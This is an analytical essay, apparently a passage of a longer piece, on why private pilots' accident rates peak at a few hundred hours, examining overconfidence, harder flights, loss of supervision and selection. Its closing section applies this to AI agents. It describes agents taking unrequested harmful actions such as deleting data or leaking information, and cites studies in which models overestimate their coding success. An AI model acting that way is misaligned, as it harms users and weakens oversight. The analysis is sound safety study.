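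Weather accidents may well be more common than average among pilots with a few hundred hours. In NTSB records from the same eight years, they were more likely than other general aviation accidents to involve less-experienced pilots. But a doubling seems unlikely, and while some of these pilots will have been overconfident, others will have misjudged the weather. If overconfidence is the main cause of the peak, much of its effect must come through other demanding flights, such as taking off from a short runway with a heavy load, flying low to look at something on the ground, or stretching the fuel supply to avoid a stop. Researchers have studied few of those decisions in simulators.

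## Harder flights after the instructor leaves

A pilot with 300 hours could have more accidents per hour than a student without misjudging anything, because she makes harder flights. Before the checkride, her instructor can cancel any solo flight that looks too difficult, and she mostly flies alone in daylight, in good weather and close to home. Afterwards she can take friends away for the weekend and come back after dark in an aircraft she first flew last month. Most of these are reasons people learn to fly, but each adds danger.

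After the checkride, the pilot flies without supervision, and her mix of easy and demanding flights begins to shift. Supervision ends on one day, so losing it should raise the accident rate in a single step. The mix shifts over years, as she plans longer trips and buys a faster aircraft, so it can keep pushing the rate up for hundreds of hours. That could explain the later rise in Knecht's yearly rates, which the end of supervision can't.

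### Supervision and difficulty, one at a time

The cleanest way to separate the effect of harder flights from the effect of losing the instructor would be to change only one at a time.

Advanced training comes close to showing the effect of harder flying alone, because the pilot still has an instructor. Many pilots return to instruction after the private certificate to learn instrument flying or a new aircraft. The Air Safety Institute's *Accidents During Flight Instruction* (2020) reports that fatal accidents were more common in advanced instruction than in primary training, and that deaths were most common during instrument training. These pilots had more experience than beginners, so the difficulty of the flying is the obvious explanation. The comparison would be weaker if pilots spend more hours in advanced lessons than in primary ones.

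A new private pilot flying the same local circuits she flew as a student would have lost only her instructor's supervision. Nobody records the hours pilots spend on such flights, so the effect of supervision alone is unknown. Supervision also works partly by keeping a student's flights easier, as when an instructor cancels a trip because of a strong crosswind.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the head of the FAA, points out that career pilots answer to employers, aircraft owners and customers after training. People who fly for pleasure have only a review every two years. The NTSB concluded that the safety of personal flying may depend more on the individual pilot's skill and judgment.

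### How much more dangerous the demanding flights are

Most published figures on weather, darkness and distance give the chance that an accident kills someone, not the chance of having one.

Li and Baker report in *Crash Risk in General Aviation* that crashes in instrument conditions accounted for 9 percent of general aviation crashes but 28 percent of pilot deaths. A pilot who crashed in such conditions was therefore about four times as likely to die as one who crashed in clear weather. The NTSB gives similar proportions for weather-related accidents, which make up 6 percent of all accidents and cause more than a quarter of the deaths.

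These shares don't show how likely a flight in cloud is to crash, because that also depends on how many hours pilots spend there. If 9 percent of all flying hours were in instrument conditions, the crash rate per hour would be no higher there than in clear air, but the pilot's risk of death per hour would be about four times as high because the crashes are deadlier. If only 5 percent of hours were in instrument conditions, the risk of death would be more than seven times as high.

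Accidents at night are also more likely to be fatal. AOPA's *Accident and Incident Analysis* reports 464 fixed-wing accidents at night from 2017 to 2021, of which 150, or 32 percent, were fatal. They made up 7 percent of all accidents and 16 percent of fatal ones. This implies that about 13 percent of the other accidents were fatal, so night accidents were about two and a half times as likely to be fatal. In accidents from 1985 to 1999, the risk of death was more than twice as high at night. AOPA attributes much of the danger to the lack of a clear horizon.

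Distance matters partly because it takes pilots away from runways. In Li and Baker's figures, 36 percent of crashes away from airports were fatal, compared with 6 percent of crashes at airports. A student practising landings is near a runway most of the time, while a pilot on a 200-mile trip is rarely near one. The weather also has more time to change on a long trip.

*Fatal General Aviation Accidents in Furtherance of Business (1996–2015)* (Burgess, Boyd and Boyd, 2018) gives counts for all three hazards in accidents involving single-engine aircraft whose pilots were travelling on their own business. The percentages here are calculated from those counts.

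| Business flights that ended in an accident | Accidents | Fatal | Share fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned distance under about 122 nautical miles | 77 | 17 | 22% |
| About 123 to 258 nautical miles | 77 | 32 | 42% |
| Over 258 nautical miles | 77 | 29 | 38% |
| Daylight | 198 | 53 | 27% |
| Dusk, dawn or night | 56 | 29 | 52% |
| Visual conditions | 210 | 53 | 25% |
| Instrument conditions | 40 | 29 | 73% |

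The rows overlap because a long flight is more likely to end after dark or run into bad weather. Multiplying the hazards together would therefore exaggerate the danger. The share of fatal accidents also stops rising with distance after the shortest third of flights.

Figures for the chance of an accident are scarcer. Li and Baker report that general aviation's crash rate per flight hour in Alaska was nearly three times the national average, which suggests that difficult terrain and weather also make crashes more frequent. The best figure for distance is from the NTSB study described below, in which flights planned for 300 nautical miles or more had 4.6 times the odds of a weather accident.

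The effect of passengers is harder to quantify. Their weight means the aircraft needs more runway and climbs more slowly, and if they expect to be home by Sunday evening, the pilot may find it harder to turn back.

### An invented example

The following example shows how a change in mission mix could produce a peak by itself. All of its numbers are made up. Suppose that flights come in three kinds, and that a beginner would have these fatal accident rates per 100,000 hours on them:

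- supervised flights: 0.5
- ordinary unsupervised flights: 1.5
- demanding flights, such as long trips at night or in poor weather: 6

Skill improves with experience and reduces the risk on every kind of flight by the same proportion. If *k* is the skill multiplier, and *s*, *o* and *d* are the shares of supervised, ordinary and demanding flying, then

rate = *k* × (0.5*s* + 1.5*o* + 6*d*)

| Total hours | Supervised | Ordinary | Demanding | Skill multiplier |
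|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1 |
| 300 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 55% | 40% | 0.5 |

The rates are then

50 hours: 1 × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.70

300 hours: 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.90 + 1.80) = 2.20

2,000 hours: 0.5 × (0.025 + 0.825 + 2.40) = 1.63

In the example, the fatal accident rate triples between 50 and 300 hours and then falls by about a quarter, even though no pilot is overconfident and each is safer on any given flight at 300 hours than at 50. Each pilot could know all of these risks exactly.

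We can see how much of the peak comes from losing the instructor by replacing all the demanding flights with ordinary ones. For comparison, we can add another invented row for a pilot with 100 hours who has just passed her test. She does 10 percent of her flying under supervision, 85 percent on ordinary flights and 5 percent on demanding ones, and her skill multiplier is 0.95.

| Total hours | Rate with demanding flights | Rate with ordinary flights instead |
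|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| 300 | 2.20 | 1.12 |
| 2,000 | 1.63 | 0.73 |

Losing the instructor is enough to produce a peak in the accident rate, but that peak comes right after the checkride, and the rate then falls as pilots gain skill. If pilots also take on demanding flights, the rate keeps rising until 300 hours.

The accident rate falls after 300 hours because pilots' growing skill outweighs the increasing difficulty of their flights. If skill had cut the risk by less than about 32% by 2,000 hours, the rate would still be rising.

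The example's rates are invented, but the one for supervised flights is close to Liberty University's figure for training in the early 2000s. Li and Baker's rate for all general aviation at about the same time, 1.31, falls between the example's lowest and highest rates. The shares of each kind of flight are guesses, and the example's result depends mostly on them.

### Business flights are safer than they should be

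Burgess and colleagues found that business flights had a lower fatal accident rate than recreational flights. They had expected the more demanding business flights to have the higher rate, because business travellers have appointments to keep and may fly farther, at night and in worse weather than people flying for pleasure. In 1996–2000, business flights had 3.4 fatal accidents per million hours and recreational flights had 10.1. Over the whole twenty years, the business rate was three to six times lower.

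Burgess and colleagues calculated these rates from the hours in the FAA's activity survey, so misclassified flying would distort them. They think owners are more likely to under-report business flying than over-report it, because insurers charge more for it. If so, the true gap is even wider.

One proposed explanation is experience. Among pilots who had fatal accidents, business pilots had a median of 1,008 total hours, compared with 511 for recreational pilots, and 73 percent of the business pilots had an instrument rating, compared with 51 percent of the recreational pilots. But business pilots who didn't have fatal accidents may have had more or fewer hours.

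In the invented example, suppose business travellers split their time equally between ordinary and demanding flights. Their rate would be 3.75 before any allowance for skill. To bring it down to a third of the 300-hour pilot's 2.20, their skill, ratings and equipment would have to cut the risk fivefold. The example allows a twofold cut at 2,000 hours.

A fivefold cut seems large. More likely, business flights are less demanding than Burgess and colleagues assumed, or business pilots choose their weather more carefully than one might expect of people with appointments to keep. The accidents do look like those of harder flights, since 33 percent of business accidents were fatal, compared with 22 percent of recreational ones. A changing mix of flights could still explain the peak among newer pilots, but the result shows that a harder mix need not lead to a high accident rate.

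### The NTSB's comparison of flights in the same weather

The NTSB's *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents*, adopted in 2005, is the strongest study of pilots in difficult conditions. It avoids the problem of unknown flight hours by comparing pilots who were flying in the same weather.

Investigators collected data on 72 accidents that happened between August 2003 and April 2004 in instrument conditions or in visual conditions close to the legal minimum. For each accident, study managers looked for flights that had ended safely in the same weather, within 30 miles and 30 minutes of it. The comparison flights also had to be under the same flight rules and in aircraft with the same number and type of engines.

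Flight-tracking software supplied the registration numbers of aircraft on instrument flight plans. To find pilots flying visually, the managers contacted airports and businesses near the accident and along the route. They collected 135 comparison flights. Every pilot they reached agreed to take part, and most interviews took place within 72 hours of the accident.

This kind of study can't give the rate of accidents, because the researchers decide how many accident-free flights to include. It produces an odds ratio instead. The flight instructor Turner reports in *Weathers Risk* that the pilot owned the aircraft in 76 percent of the accident flights and 56 percent of the others. The odds of ownership are 76 to 24 in the first group and 56 to 44 in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.5. When accidents are rare, an odds ratio is close to the ratio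 of the risks.

Owners may also differ from other pilots in their ratings or the length of their trips, so the NTSB put nine factors into one statistical model:

| Factor | Odds of a weather accident, other factors held constant | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| No instrument rating | 4.8 times higher (95% interval 1.8 to 12.8) | 0.002 |
| First certificate after age 25 | 3.4 to 4.8 times higher, depending on age | 0.004 |
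| Previous accident or incident | 3.1 times higher (1.1 to 8.7) | 0.029 |
| Planned flight of 300 nautical miles or more | 4.6 times higher (1.6 to 13.8) | 0.049 |
| Purpose of flight | No significant difference | 0.152 |
| Pass rate on practical tests | No significant difference | 0.173 |
| Aircraft ownership | No significant difference | 0.279 |
| Highest certificate | No significant difference | 0.533 |
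| Total flight hours | No significant difference | 0.788 |

The *p*-value for distance covers all the bands together. The comparison flights had passed near the accident at about the same time, so the 4.6 isn't just a result of long flights having more time to crash. A pilot far from home may be more tired, have an older forecast, or be more reluctant to land short of her destination.

Comparisons of accident rates can mislead when pilots make different kinds of flights, as the instrument rating shows. Among pilots flying in the same weather, those without the rating had nearly five times the odds of a weather accident as those with it. But Turner reports that 68 percent of accident pilots had the rating, against 51 percent of all active pilots, and those two figures alone would suggest that the rating doubles a pilot's odds of a weather accident. Rated pilots have a large share of these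 accidents because they fly in bad weather much more often.

The evidence linking test failures to weather accidents is weaker than the NTSB's conclusion suggests. The agency told the FAA that failing knowledge or practical tests was associated with these accidents, and accident pilots more often had pass rates below 70 percent. But the link with practical tests was no longer significant after controlling for the other factors, and the model did not include knowledge tests. Pilots who fail tests may also tend to start flying later or never get an instrument rating.

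Previous accidents remained significant in the model, whether or not they involved weather. Turner reports that accident pilots averaged about 1,300 total hours and the others 2,270, so the accident pilots had generally had less flying time in which to have earlier accidents. Some pilots seem to be persistently more at risk than others, for whatever reason.

The finding about age is the hardest to interpret. According to Turner, the pilots who had accidents had earned their first certificate at an average age of 35. The NTSB thought physical ageing was an unlikely cause, because pilots who had started by 25 did best, and the decline that usually comes with age begins around 60. It suggested that people who start young often want a flying career, and so train full-time and fly under an employer's oversight. That would support the idea that supervision protects pilots, but the study didn't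 measure oversight. Its closest measure, whether the flight was paid, made no significant difference in the model.

### What holding the weather constant can show

The result for total hours at first seems to undermine the idea of a dangerous stage. If pilots are most at risk at a few hundred hours, pilots with that much experience should stand out in weather accidents.

But the NTSB compared accident flights with other flights in the same weather, so its method can't detect differences in how often pilots meet bad weather. If pilots with 300 hours flew into marginal weather three times as often as pilots with 80, and each such flight was equally risky for both groups, the 300-hour pilots would have three times as many weather accidents per hour of flying. They would also account for three times as many of the comparison flights, so the study would find no effect of experience.

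We would therefore expect the NTSB's result if the kinds of flights pilots make caused the peak and experience made little difference once a pilot was in bad weather, but we would also expect it if there were no peak. The result counts most clearly against the view that a 300-hour pilot handles the same weather much worse than other pilots do.

Even that conclusion is limited. Turner says the NTSB sorted pilots into four groups: under 500 hours, 500 to 1,500, 1,500 to 3,000 and over 3,000. Craig's band therefore falls in the same group as beginners. There were only 72 accidents, an average of 18 per group. The model also held the instrument rating constant, which removes some of the benefit of experience because pilots need flight time to earn the rating.

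An FAA comparison that did not control for weather found that pilots who had accidents after flying from visual into instrument conditions had fewer hours and fewer certificates than a comparison group of other general aviation pilots. The two results are compatible if lacking an instrument rating matters more than having fewer hours, because most pilots without the rating are also less experienced.

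Because the NTSB studied flights in the same weather, neither of its groups includes pilots who looked at the forecast and stayed home. That decision may be the most important one of all.

The study also suggests that the invented example may overstate how much pilots' skill improves with hours. The NTSB cites a 2002 survey by Burian in which pilots' weather knowledge did not increase with total hours, after accounting for certificate level. Burian concluded that pilots generally need formal training to learn about weather and can't be expected to learn it just by flying. They may not have learned much about it in their first training either. At the time of the NTSB's letter, about 12 of the 60 questions on the private pilot knowledge test were about weather, so an applicant who got all of them wrong could still score 80 percent. For weather flights, then, the skill multiplier may stay close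 to 1 until a pilot takes further training.

### The first hours in a new aircraft

A private pilot can fly most single-engine airplanes on her existing certificate, although faster or more complicated ones require a one-time endorsement from an instructor. Changing aircraft makes her partly a beginner again, because the new one may land faster, use fuel at a different rate and have its switches in different places. If pilots tend to move up to a more powerful aircraft at 100 to 300 hours, the change could add to the accident peak.

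There is little direct evidence on this. Burgess and colleagues report that, among pilots in fatal accidents, recreational pilots had a median of 150 hours in the make and model that crashed, and a quarter had 45 or fewer. The business pilots had a median of 123, although they had about twice as many total hours.

Whether a quarter of the accidents is a disproportionate share depends on how often pilots change aircraft. If they changed every 150 hours, they would do 30 percent of their flying with 45 hours or fewer in the type, so a quarter of the accidents would be no more than expected. If they changed every 450 hours, they would do only 10 percent of their flying that way, and those early hours would be about three times as dangerous as the later ones. Burgess and colleagues had no information on pilots without accidents, so either could be true.

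Doctors' accident rates are a second, indirect clue. Li and Baker report that physician pilots crash more often per flight hour than other pilots, and suggest that doctors may buy high-performance aircraft that take more time to master than their schedules allow. They also mention that doctors may fly when tired or in bad weather to keep up with a busy practice, so the aircraft may explain little of the higher rate. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many hours accident-free pilots had in their aircraft, which the NTSB could have asked its 135 comparison pilots.

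### Whether taking a hard flight early is overconfidence

Someone who favours Craig's explanation can accept all of this and reply that pilots choose demanding flights at 200 hours because they are overconfident. Overconfidence would then cause accidents by leading pilots to take harder flights.

This is probably true of some pilots. In the simulator studies, pilots who flew on into poor visibility tended to rate their own ability more highly. Boyd and Scharf, in *Deficient aeronautical decision-making contributions to fatal general aviation accidents*, found that in the fatal accidents they traced to bad decisions about the environment, the most common mistake, at 56 percent, was taking off into bad weather that had been forecast. Private pilots with an instrument rating were overrepresented in these accidents, by more than ninefold where they had ignored an icing forecast and threefold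 for thunderstorms.

The instrument rating may have made these pilots feel ready for weather it doesn't prepare them for. The threefold figure for thunderstorms is better evidence of this overconfidence than the ninefold figure for icing, since any pilot can fly into a thunderstorm. Ice forms on aircraft mainly in cloud, where pilots without the rating aren't allowed to fly, so the ninefold figure may mostly reflect rated pilots' greater exposure to ice.

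But the reply fails as a general claim, because a flight can be dangerous without the pilot misjudging it. In the invented example, a pilot with 300 hours has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of a fatal accident on a demanding three-hour flight. She is overconfident if she thinks the risk is 1 in 50,000, but not if she thinks it is 1 in 7,000 and goes because her sister is getting married. The flight adds the same amount to the accident rate either way, so we can't tell from accident records whether she was overconfident.

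Waiting to make harder flights may not reduce the risk, because some skills can be learned only on flights that require them. If the first 20 hours of night flying are dangerous whenever a pilot does them, putting them off until she has 1,000 total hours only delays the risk.

The two explanations predict different changes in the mix of flights. If pilots choose hard flights because they overrate themselves, the share of demanding flights should peak at a few hundred hours and shrink as they learn their limits. If they choose them because they want to travel and are now able to, the share should keep rising, as it does in the example, while growing skill gradually lowers the accident rate.

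Pilots usually log their night hours, cross-country hours and time in instrument conditions, along with a running total. A few hundred logbooks from pilots who had passed 1,000 hours would show which pattern is more accurate, and the guessed shares in the example could be replaced with real ones.

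## Pilots who quit or change category

The accident rate could fall after the peak because pilots become more skilled, but it would also fall if the riskier pilots stopped flying and the rest became no safer. Pilots with 1,000 hours would then be safer on average than pilots with 300 because the riskier ones would have quit before reaching 1,000. This is selection, a change in a group's average risk that comes from who joins or leaves it.

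*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) sets out the general argument with examples from outside aviation. Released convicts become less likely to reoffend as time passes, but this can happen even if no individual gradually reforms. If some convicts are already reformed and others are incorrigible, the incorrigible reoffend sooner and drop out of the group under observation, so the rate among those who remain falls.

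If *r*₁ is the risk in the riskier group, *r*₂ the risk in the safer one, and *w* the riskier group's share of the people who remain, then

average risk = *w* × *r*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *r*₂

In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 80 percent of people start with a risk of 0.06 per period and 20 percent with a risk of 0.01. The average risk among those remaining starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 periods, when few of the riskier group are left, but it can never fall below 0.01.

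Selection of this kind can explain only a decline in the accident rate. For the rate to peak, something must also raise the risk, and Vaupel and Yashin show that a group's rate can then fall even if no individual's risk does. Their example is divorce, which becomes more common in the first years of marriage and then less common. They assume that 5 percent of couples never divorce and that the risk for the other 95 percent rises steadily for as long as they stay married. The group's divorce rate still peaks and then drops to about 15 percent of its highest value, because by then most of the couples still married are the ones who never divorce. Among pilots, harder flights could cause the accident rate to rise, and quitting could cause it to fall.

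### Why deaths are not enough

Suppose that 100 pilots in a group of 1,000 have 10 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, and the other 900 have 1. These numbers are invented. The average is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90

If every fatal accident kills the pilot, a risky pilot's chance of surviving 1,000 hours is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent, and a careful pilot's is e^(−0.01), or 99 percent. Of 100 risky pilots and 900 careful ones, about 90 and 891 survive. The risky share falls only from 10 percent to 9.2 percent, and the average rate from 1.90 to 1.83 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours.

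Deaths do so little because even the risky pilots mostly survive. The invented average is already about three times the 2024 fatal accident rate for non-commercial airplanes, so realistic numbers would produce an even smaller effect. Quitting can remove far more people:

| Who leaves over 1,000 hours | Risky pilots left | Careful pilots left | Average fatal accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 100 | 900 | 1.90 |
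| Only pilots who die | 90 | 891 | 1.83 |
| Every pilot who has an accident of any kind | 52 | 843 | 1.52 |
| Half the risky pilots quit, no one dies | 50 | 900 | 1.47 |
| Half the risky pilots quit, and some pilots die | 45 | 891 | 1.43 |
| Half of each group quits, no one dies | 50 | 450 | 1.90 |
| Half the careful pilots quit, no one dies | 100 | 450 | 2.64 |

The third row assumes that 15.4 percent of accidents are fatal in both groups, the 2024 share for all general aviation, and that every survivor quits flying. Many survivors presumably continue, so accidents must have a weaker effect on who stays than this row shows.

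When half the risky pilots quit and some pilots die, the average falls by about a quarter, which is roughly how much Knecht's yearly rate for unrated pilots falls between 500 and 1,000 hours. Selection could therefore produce a decline of that size without any learning. With these numbers, it could not produce all of the 58 percent fall in his curve between 500 and 2,000 hours, because the average can't go below 1.00 even if every risky pilot leaves.

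The last two rows show that quitting does not necessarily lower the average. It has no effect if both groups quit equally often, and it raises the average if careful pilots are the ones who leave. A cautious pilot may be more likely to sell her share in the airplane when she realises that she flies too little to stay sharp.

### Lasting differences between pilots

Selection also requires pilots to differ in lasting ways. McCarthy, Grabowski and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested one such difference, a history of drink-driving, in *Driving-while-intoxicated history as a risk marker for general aviation pilots* (2005). They followed 335,672 pilots from 1994 to 2000, 3.4 percent of whom had a drink-driving record at the start. After adjustment for other characteristics, pilots with a record were 43 percent more likely to crash during the study (95 percent confidence interval, 15 to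 77 percent).

Pilots' driving records from before the study thus predicted plane crashes years later. Drinking in the cockpit isn't the only possible explanation, since a driving record may also indicate a general willingness to take chances.

But the effect on the average risk is tiny. If the other pilots have a risk of 1, the average is 1 + 0.034 × 0.43, or about 1.015. If every pilot with a drink-driving record quit, the average would fall by 1.4 percent, which is also the share of crashes that McCarthy and colleagues attributed to the record. So selection on this trait alone could not produce a visible decline.

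The NTSB found that an earlier accident roughly tripled the odds of a weather accident, which suggests larger differences in risk between pilots. In the invented group, just over half of the pilots who have an accident come from the risky tenth, so those who have had one are on average about three times as accident-prone as the whole group. The invented mix is therefore not absurd, though the NTSB's estimate is so imprecise that many other mixes would fit it too.

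### Who stops flying, and when

Many pilots stop flying. AOPA's *Rusty Pilots* counts more than 500,000 lapsed pilots under 75 in the United States. The FAA counted 887,519 active pilots at the end of 2025, including 370,286 students and 174,155 holders of private certificates, according to AVweb's *FAA Pilot Population Climbs Again In 2025* (2026). AOPA made its count more than a decade earlier, but lapsed pilots seem to be about as numerous as active pilots past the student stage.

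When so many pilots quit, even a modest difference between the quitting rates of risky and careful pilots has a large effect on the average rate. If 85 percent of the risky pilots in the invented group quit and 74 percent of the careful ones did, about three-quarters of the group would be gone and the average rate would fall from 1.90 to 1.54.

No one has published how many flight hours pilots have when they quit. MLS-12D (2003), a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe, recalled reading that more than 75 percent of private pilots quit within five years, but couldn't find the source. If that figure were right, most pilots who quit would do so inside Craig's band, because a pilot who qualifies with 65 hours and flies 30 to 50 hours a year has 215 to 315 hours after five years.

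Official counts don't reliably show who has quit. The FAA's *U.S. Civil Airmen Statistics* counts as active anyone with a pilot certificate and a valid medical certificate, whether or not they fly. It also misses some pilots who still fly. AOPA telephoned 300 supposedly lapsed pilots and found that 7 percent were still flying, under rules for light sport aircraft that don't require a medical.

AOPA's survey gives little support to the idea that riskier pilots are more likely to quit. Its staff expected clear differences between current and lapsed pilots but found few. Both groups named cost as their greatest challenge. Lapsed pilots were a little more likely to be married with children and earned a little less. Current pilots held about 25 percent more ratings, perhaps because better-trained pilots stay, or only because pilots who stay have more time to earn ratings. The survey didn't measure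 accident risk, and a pilot who quit after a frightening flight may have given cost as the reason.

Better evidence comes from pilots who have nearly stopped flying. *Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* (2025), a study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, tracked 90 airplanes for eight months, each belonging to one private pilot without an instrument rating. The median flying time was 6 hours, and 24 of the airplanes never flew. Some owners may have flown other aircraft. But a pilot who flies 6 hours every eight months, or 9 hours a year, needs 11 years to add 100 hours, so she will probably never reach the 1,000-hour group even if she never decides to quit.

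Pilots who rarely fly are probably also more dangerous per hour. The same researchers cite earlier work in which new private pilots who flew about 5 hours in eight months did worse on their old test manoeuvres than those who flew about 51. The skill that faded most was slow flight, which is controlling the aircraft near its minimum flying speed, as pilots must when they come in to land. Total hours therefore partly reflect how often pilots fly, and those most out of practice tend to stay in the low-hour bands.

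The researchers also surveyed 126 private pilots recruited through aviation newsletters and online forums. The median respondent had held a certificate for 20 years, had 813 hours and reported flying 60 hours a year. These pilots stayed, so their habits are weak evidence about those who had 200 hours when they did but later left.

Some pilots return to flying after quitting. By July 2026, AOPA said its refresher programme had helped 15,000 lapsed pilots return. Someone who stopped at 200 hours and comes back after 15 years is still a 200-hour pilot in the accident records. One flight school's rule of thumb is that she needs about 15 hours with an instructor, one for each year away. If people tend to quit at a few hundred hours, many returning pilots will be out of practice and in that same range of hours, which will raise its accident rate.

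Selection starts before pilots earn the private certificate. According to AOPA, 70 to 80 percent of student pilots drop out of training. If risky students were twice as likely to finish as careful ones, new private pilots would resemble the last row of the table, with an average of 2.64 instead of 1.90, and part of the jump in accidents after the checkride would come from a change in who is flying. If instructors tend to turn away risky students, the average would fall instead.

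### Pilots who gain an instrument rating

Some pilots leave a category in the accident data without giving up flying. In his 2012 report, Knecht listed the processes that affect accident figures at different levels of experience, and one was that pilots change category when they gain a new qualification. A pilot who earns an instrument rating at 300 hours leaves the unrated group that day, and her later record, with or without accidents, no longer counts toward it.

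Suppose half of a group of unrated pilots have 4 accidents per 100,000 hours and half have 8, for an average of 6. If all the safer ones earn the rating, the unrated average rises to 8, although nobody has become more dangerous. If the pilots who already held the rating averaged 3, the rated average rises too, because the newcomers average 4.

If safer pilots are more likely to train for the instrument rating, their leaving the unrated group could explain some of the rise in Knecht's yearly accident rate for unrated pilots between 250 and 500 hours. But they may not be more likely to, since a pilot who wants to travel whatever the weather also has a strong reason to get the rating. The NTSB found that rated pilots do better than unrated pilots in the same weather, but its comparison doesn't show whether the training made them safer or whether they were already safer.

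Knecht's two curves also cross. At 250 hours, unrated pilots have about three times the yearly accident rate of rated ones, but at 1,000 hours the rated pilots have the higher rate. The curves are unreliable at 1,000 hours, and the simplest explanation for the crossing is that rated pilots fly about four times as many hours a year. The unrated pilots who reach 1,000 hours may also be a robust remnant. Vaupel and Yashin describe similar crossovers in death rates, where a disadvantaged population can seem to become healthier than an advantaged one in old age because its frailest members died early.

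### Airline hours in the logbook

Knecht's list also includes commercial pilots who fly small aircraft in their spare time. Their total flight hours include their paid flying, which is much safer. He put the fatal accident rate in general aviation at about 40 times that of the large airlines. A captain with 5,000 total hours may have only 200 in small aircraft, but if she crashes one, the accident counts in the 5,000-hour band.

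Pilots who quit or change category can make experience look more protective than it is. For example, a high-hour band might contain 100 hobby pilots who each fly small aircraft for 50 hours a year and 100 airline pilots who each fly them for 10. If both groups have 8 accidents per 100,000 hours in small aircraft, the yearly accident rate per pilot is 0.40 percent for the hobby pilots, 0.08 percent for the airline pilots, and 0.24 percent for the whole band. The band's rate is 40 percent lower than that of a low-hour band made up only of such hobby pilots, even though the risk per hour in small aircraft is the same.

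An airline certificate normally requires 1,500 hours, so pilots who move into that category mainly influence the high-hour end of the curve and have little to do with a peak at 300 or 500 hours. Researchers could avoid this effect by sorting pilots by their hours in small aircraft, which many logbooks record separately.

### Following the same pilots

If the decline in the accident rate comes from learning, a pilot with 300 hours can expect to be safer at 1,000. If it comes from selection, she will be as dangerous at 1,000 hours as she is now, and the group's rate will be lower only because riskier pilots have left it.

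It also affects how researchers judge safety training. Suppose a course halves the accident rate of the risky tenth and does nothing for the rest. At first it lowers the average rate by 0.50. Once half the risky pilots in both the trained and untrained groups have quit, it lowers the average by only 0.26. An evaluator would conclude that the training wears off, although it still halves the risky pilots' accident rate. Vaupel and Yashin point out that assigning people to the course at random doesn't prevent this mistake.

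Researchers would have to follow the same pilots over time to separate the two explanations. Knecht notes in his 2015 report that a pilot's total flight hours are rarely available for two different dates. Li and colleagues followed professional pilots for a decade, but the lower crash risk they found in the more experienced group could partly reflect weak pilots losing their jobs before they reached 5,000 hours.

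Even with the right records, studying only pilots who reached 1,000 hours would be misleading, because it would leave out those who died earlier and so make early flying look safer than it was. A fairer test would take everyone who was alive and still flying at 300 hours, count their non-fatal accidents between 100 and 300 hours, and compare those who quit before 500 hours with those who carried on. If those who quit had more accidents, selection plays a part. If the two groups had the same record and the accident rate of those who carried on later fell, those pilots probably learned from experience or began choosing easier flights.

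With 10,000 pilots in each group, the comparison would cover two million flight hours per group. At the overall 2024 accident rate, each group would have about 62 non-fatal accidents, enough to detect a 50 percent excess among the pilots who quit but not a 20 percent excess. McCarthy and colleagues' study was more than 16 times that size, so there are enough pilots, but the comparison lacks a yearly record of each pilot's hours that shows when they stopped.

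## What the pilot evidence predicts for moderately capable AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands and editing files. A moderately capable agent is good enough for people to trust it with important work, but it can't reliably recognise the limits of its competence. Private pilots with 200 hours may be in a similar position, so the explanations for their accidents may help predict when agents will have accidents. Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming, where they are already common.

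For an agent, an accident here means a harmful action that the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data, leaking information or stopping a service. The number of accidents is

accidents = *N* × *p* × (1 − *q*)

*N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the average number of harmful actions an agent attempts per task, and *q* is the share of those attempts that a person or a safeguard stops. With a million tasks, one harmful attempt per 10,000 tasks, and half the attempts stopped, there would be 50 accidents.

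Heavier use increases *N*. Overconfidence and harder tasks increase *p*, and removing approval lowers *q*. Selection changes the average *p* across the models in use, but not the *p* of any one model.

### Five predictions

| Explanation | Prediction for AI agents | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Accidents per task peak at the capability where an agent's estimate of its success most exceeds its success rate | The peak is somewhere else, or there is none |
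| Exposure | Accident numbers follow the amount of use, not capability | Accidents per task differ between weak and strong agents |
| Harder tasks | Abler agents get riskier work, so accidents per task need not fall | Abler agents have just as many accidents on the same task |
| Lost supervision | Accidents per task jump when someone removes approval | The rate stays level after effective approval ends |
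| Selection | Withdrawing bad models improves the average record, although no model becomes safer | Individual models' own rates fall |

The overconfidence prediction needs another assumption before it gives a peak between weak and strong agents. Suppose agents can decline tasks, and accidents happen only when they attempt a task and fail. These figures are invented:

| Agent | Attempts per 100 tasks offered | Success rate on attempts | Failed attempts |
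|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and cautious | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Middling | 80 | 40% | 48 |
| Strong | 90 | 90% | 9 |
| Weak and bold | 80 | 10% | 72 |

Failures peak among middling agents if weaker agents are cautious. If the weaker agents are just as bold, they fail most often, and the failure rate falls as capability increases. Craig's explanation of the pilot peak similarly depends on beginners being humble.

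### How far agents overestimate themselves

Researchers measure an agent's confidence by asking it to estimate its chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for this estimate before each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the overestimate shrank steadily as general capability rose, but OpenAI's and Meta's models showed no such trend.

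*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks, which on average required changes to about four files of a real software project. After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Estimated success | Actual success | Gap in percentage points |
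|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 |

The model that solved the fewest tasks had the largest gap. The other two had similar gaps, and with only 100 tasks the difference between them means little.

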